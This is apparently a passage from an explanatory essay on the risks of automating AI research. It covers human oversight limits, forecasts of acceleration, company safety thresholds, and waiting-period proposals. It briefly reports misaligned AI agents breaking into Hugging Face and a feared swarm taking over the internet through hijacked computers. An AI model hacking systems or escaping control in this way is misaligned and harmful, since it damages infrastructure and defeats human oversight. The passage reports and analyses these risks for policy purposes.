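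The agents would probably produce more work than people could check closely. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* treats the volume of research that humans would have to supervise as a separate danger. Chan and colleagues expect a single leading company to be able to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs now. If 2,000 people supervised two million AI researchers, for example, each person would have less than 30 seconds in an eight-hour day to review the work of each AI assigned to them. They would have to check a small sample or let other AIs do most of the checking, and nobody yet knows how to make AI oversight reliable.

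As people do less of the research, they lose the practice that taught them to spot mistakes. Automation causes this more than speed does. A company that automated its research over twenty years could still end up with staff who no longer understood its models. But a slow transition would give it time to train people for supervision and to find out which parts of the work they needed to keep doing themselves.

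### Why speed might add less than it seems

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI may transform society, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. A hospital, an army or a bank has to buy a new system, connect it to the old ones, train its staff and decide what to trust it with. If this takes five years, developing a model two years sooner may not bring its harm forward by two years.

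The argument is strongest for harms that depend on adoption, such as AI replacing most workers or taking over government decisions. It is weaker for an AI that breaks into computers, because such an AI doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Slow organisations may even make that danger worse, because they also take longer to install defences.

Chan and colleagues also concede that AI might far exceed people in cyberattack and mathematics long before it does in everything else, which would give society time to respond. They add that even AI better than people at everything might not greatly speed up other technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time, and that the spread of AI could preserve some balance of power.

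Going slowly can increase the danger too, because some risks build up every year. Suppose widely available AI gives terrorists a 1% chance each year of causing an existential catastrophe, until more advanced AI provides a good defence. The total risk is about 2% if that takes two years, and about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰) if it takes twenty. A slow takeoff also leaves more time for dangerous systems to spread and for people to lose influence gradually.

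These numbers are invented, and the example works only if the more advanced AI provides a defence and doesn't cause a catastrophe itself. With these figures, a fast takeoff would still be more dangerous if speed added more than 16 percentage points to the risk of losing control. The comparison also leaves out what people could do with the eighteen extra years, such as stockpiling medicines or finding a way to align AI.

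Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that extra time has become more useful. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because alignment researchers had little to study in models that could not yet deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares alignment research at that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models show these behaviours, he believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. This is a reason to slow down near the dangerous stage rather than as early as possible.

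Faster self-improvement probably makes catastrophe more likely, because several of the protections people rely on cannot speed up tenfold. The size of the increase is a matter of judgement, and professional forecasters disagree greatly about it.

### METR's pilot forecasts

For a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people experienced in forecasting AI, whom they called experts, and ten superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on other subjects. The researchers asked both groups how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast and how that would affect society.

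The study measured progress by the growth of effective compute, which accounts for both the amount of compute used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company doubles its training compute, and its new algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute grows fourfold. Progress counted as three times as fast if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grew by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

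| Question | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats people at month-long, open-ended research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Below 0.5% |

The two groups nearly agree about acceleration once they know that AI can do long research projects, but they disagree about its consequences. Both groups considered extreme events, such as a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, much more likely if AI progress became three or ten times as fast. Their estimates rose by similar proportions, so the gap between them did not close.

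If acceleration tripled everyone's estimates of the risk of disaster, an expert's 18% would become 54%, and a superforecaster's 0.5% would become 1.5%. The expert would think preventing acceleration justified very large sacrifices, and the superforecaster might not, even though they agreed that acceleration tripled the risk.

The study compared forecasts that assumed acceleration with forecasts that made no assumption about it. The latter already include some futures with acceleration, so the comparison understates the difference from a world without any. A more serious problem is that the comparison may overstate the effect of speed. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI as general as people had arrived, so their higher estimates may reflect how capable AI would be rather than how quickly it got there. To isolate the effect of speed, a survey would have to describe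 two worlds that reach the same AI, one in two years and the other in ten.

METR treats the results as only suggestive. The experts were not a representative sample of AI researchers, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so a median of eight or ten answers is unreliable. None of the four events is an existential catastrophe, and one of them, a doubling of energy use, could be a sign of an economic boom.

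### Thresholds for automated research

Companies already address faster self-improvement in their safety policies. These policies set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards or a more thorough argument that the risk is low. A threshold for automated research is unusual because skill at AI research, unlike bioweapon skills, is mainly a sign that other dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than expected, rather than a danger in itself.

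Such a threshold has to come early enough. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It objected, among other things, that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating all of it, and that this could also contribute to the danger. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains an updated threshold for automated AI research.

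METR concluded in November that Anthropic's July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appears to have already been crossed.

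Anthropic's public estimate in August of a speed-up of less than two shows how hard it is to apply a numerical threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* recounts that METR used the private version of the report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't matter for safety, and it is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's own estimates. A company therefore can't tell on which day it passes a threshold of 2, but it could avoid this problem by acting as soon as 2 falls within the plausible range.

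### A six-week delay and a fourteen-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the decision. He called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

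The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, entered the six-week delay into its model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The postponement is so short because staff and AI agents can keep looking for better algorithms during the delay, and the eventual training run can use whatever they find.

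This estimate doesn't capture all the delay's possible benefits. For example, Anthropic might use the time to prevent theft of its weights, a benefit that depends little on when dangerous capabilities arrive. But outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway.

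In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to make later models more capable. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. A waiting period lengthens every cycle of the feedback loop, whereas the delay to pretraining happens only once.

A simple equation shows why that matters. Suppose that research advances in proportion to the ability, A, of the models doing it, and that these are always L months behind the newest ones:

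dA/dt = m · A(t − L).

Ability can still grow exponentially, but at a lower rate g, which satisfies g = m · e^(−gL). The wait slows fast loops proportionally more than slow ones. With a two-month wait, a loop that would have doubled ability every six months takes about 7.3 months to double it, while a loop that would have doubled it every month takes two months, which is half the speed.

Amodei's essay compares the wait to a control rod, which limits a nuclear reaction. In practice the effect may be modest, because companies can continue with a slightly older model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), the 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland gives similar figures:

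| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The agreement between the two analyses is weak confirmation, because both use the AI Futures Project's model. If the figures are roughly right, the proposal would gain much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

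Critics think Amodei should go much further. The mathematician Olle Häggström has compared the race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he likens the 14-day wait to slowing to 85. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He expects safe superintelligence to take many years, longer than America's lead over China. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

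In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down, and noted that competition discourages any one company or country from doing so alone.

### What a policy aimed only at self-improvement would miss

A rule against self-improvement needs a definition of it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a red line that international scientists proposed in 2024, under which no AI could improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper notes that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. A company could comply by having an employee approve changes they don't understand. A stricter rule, against any use of AI to improve AI, would forbid harmless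 improvements such as the faster matrix routine that AlphaEvolve found for Gemini.

Even a well-drafted rule would leave open the routes that don't depend on self-improvement, from Byrnes's brain-like algorithm to gradual disempowerment.

The agents broke into Hugging Face without building a better AI. Amodei treats that incident as a second reason for concern, separate from self-improvement. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His timeline depends on how fast AI advances, but a rule against automated research would not correct the agents' behaviour, and it would not have switched Anthropic's bioweapon filters back on.

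Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and consider resilience the most neglected. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion much more seriously, also recommend better medical countermeasures, emergency plans, and ways for citizens to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. A vaccine factory or a tested plan for isolating compromised computers would help whether the AI behind an attack came from automated research or from ten more years of human work.
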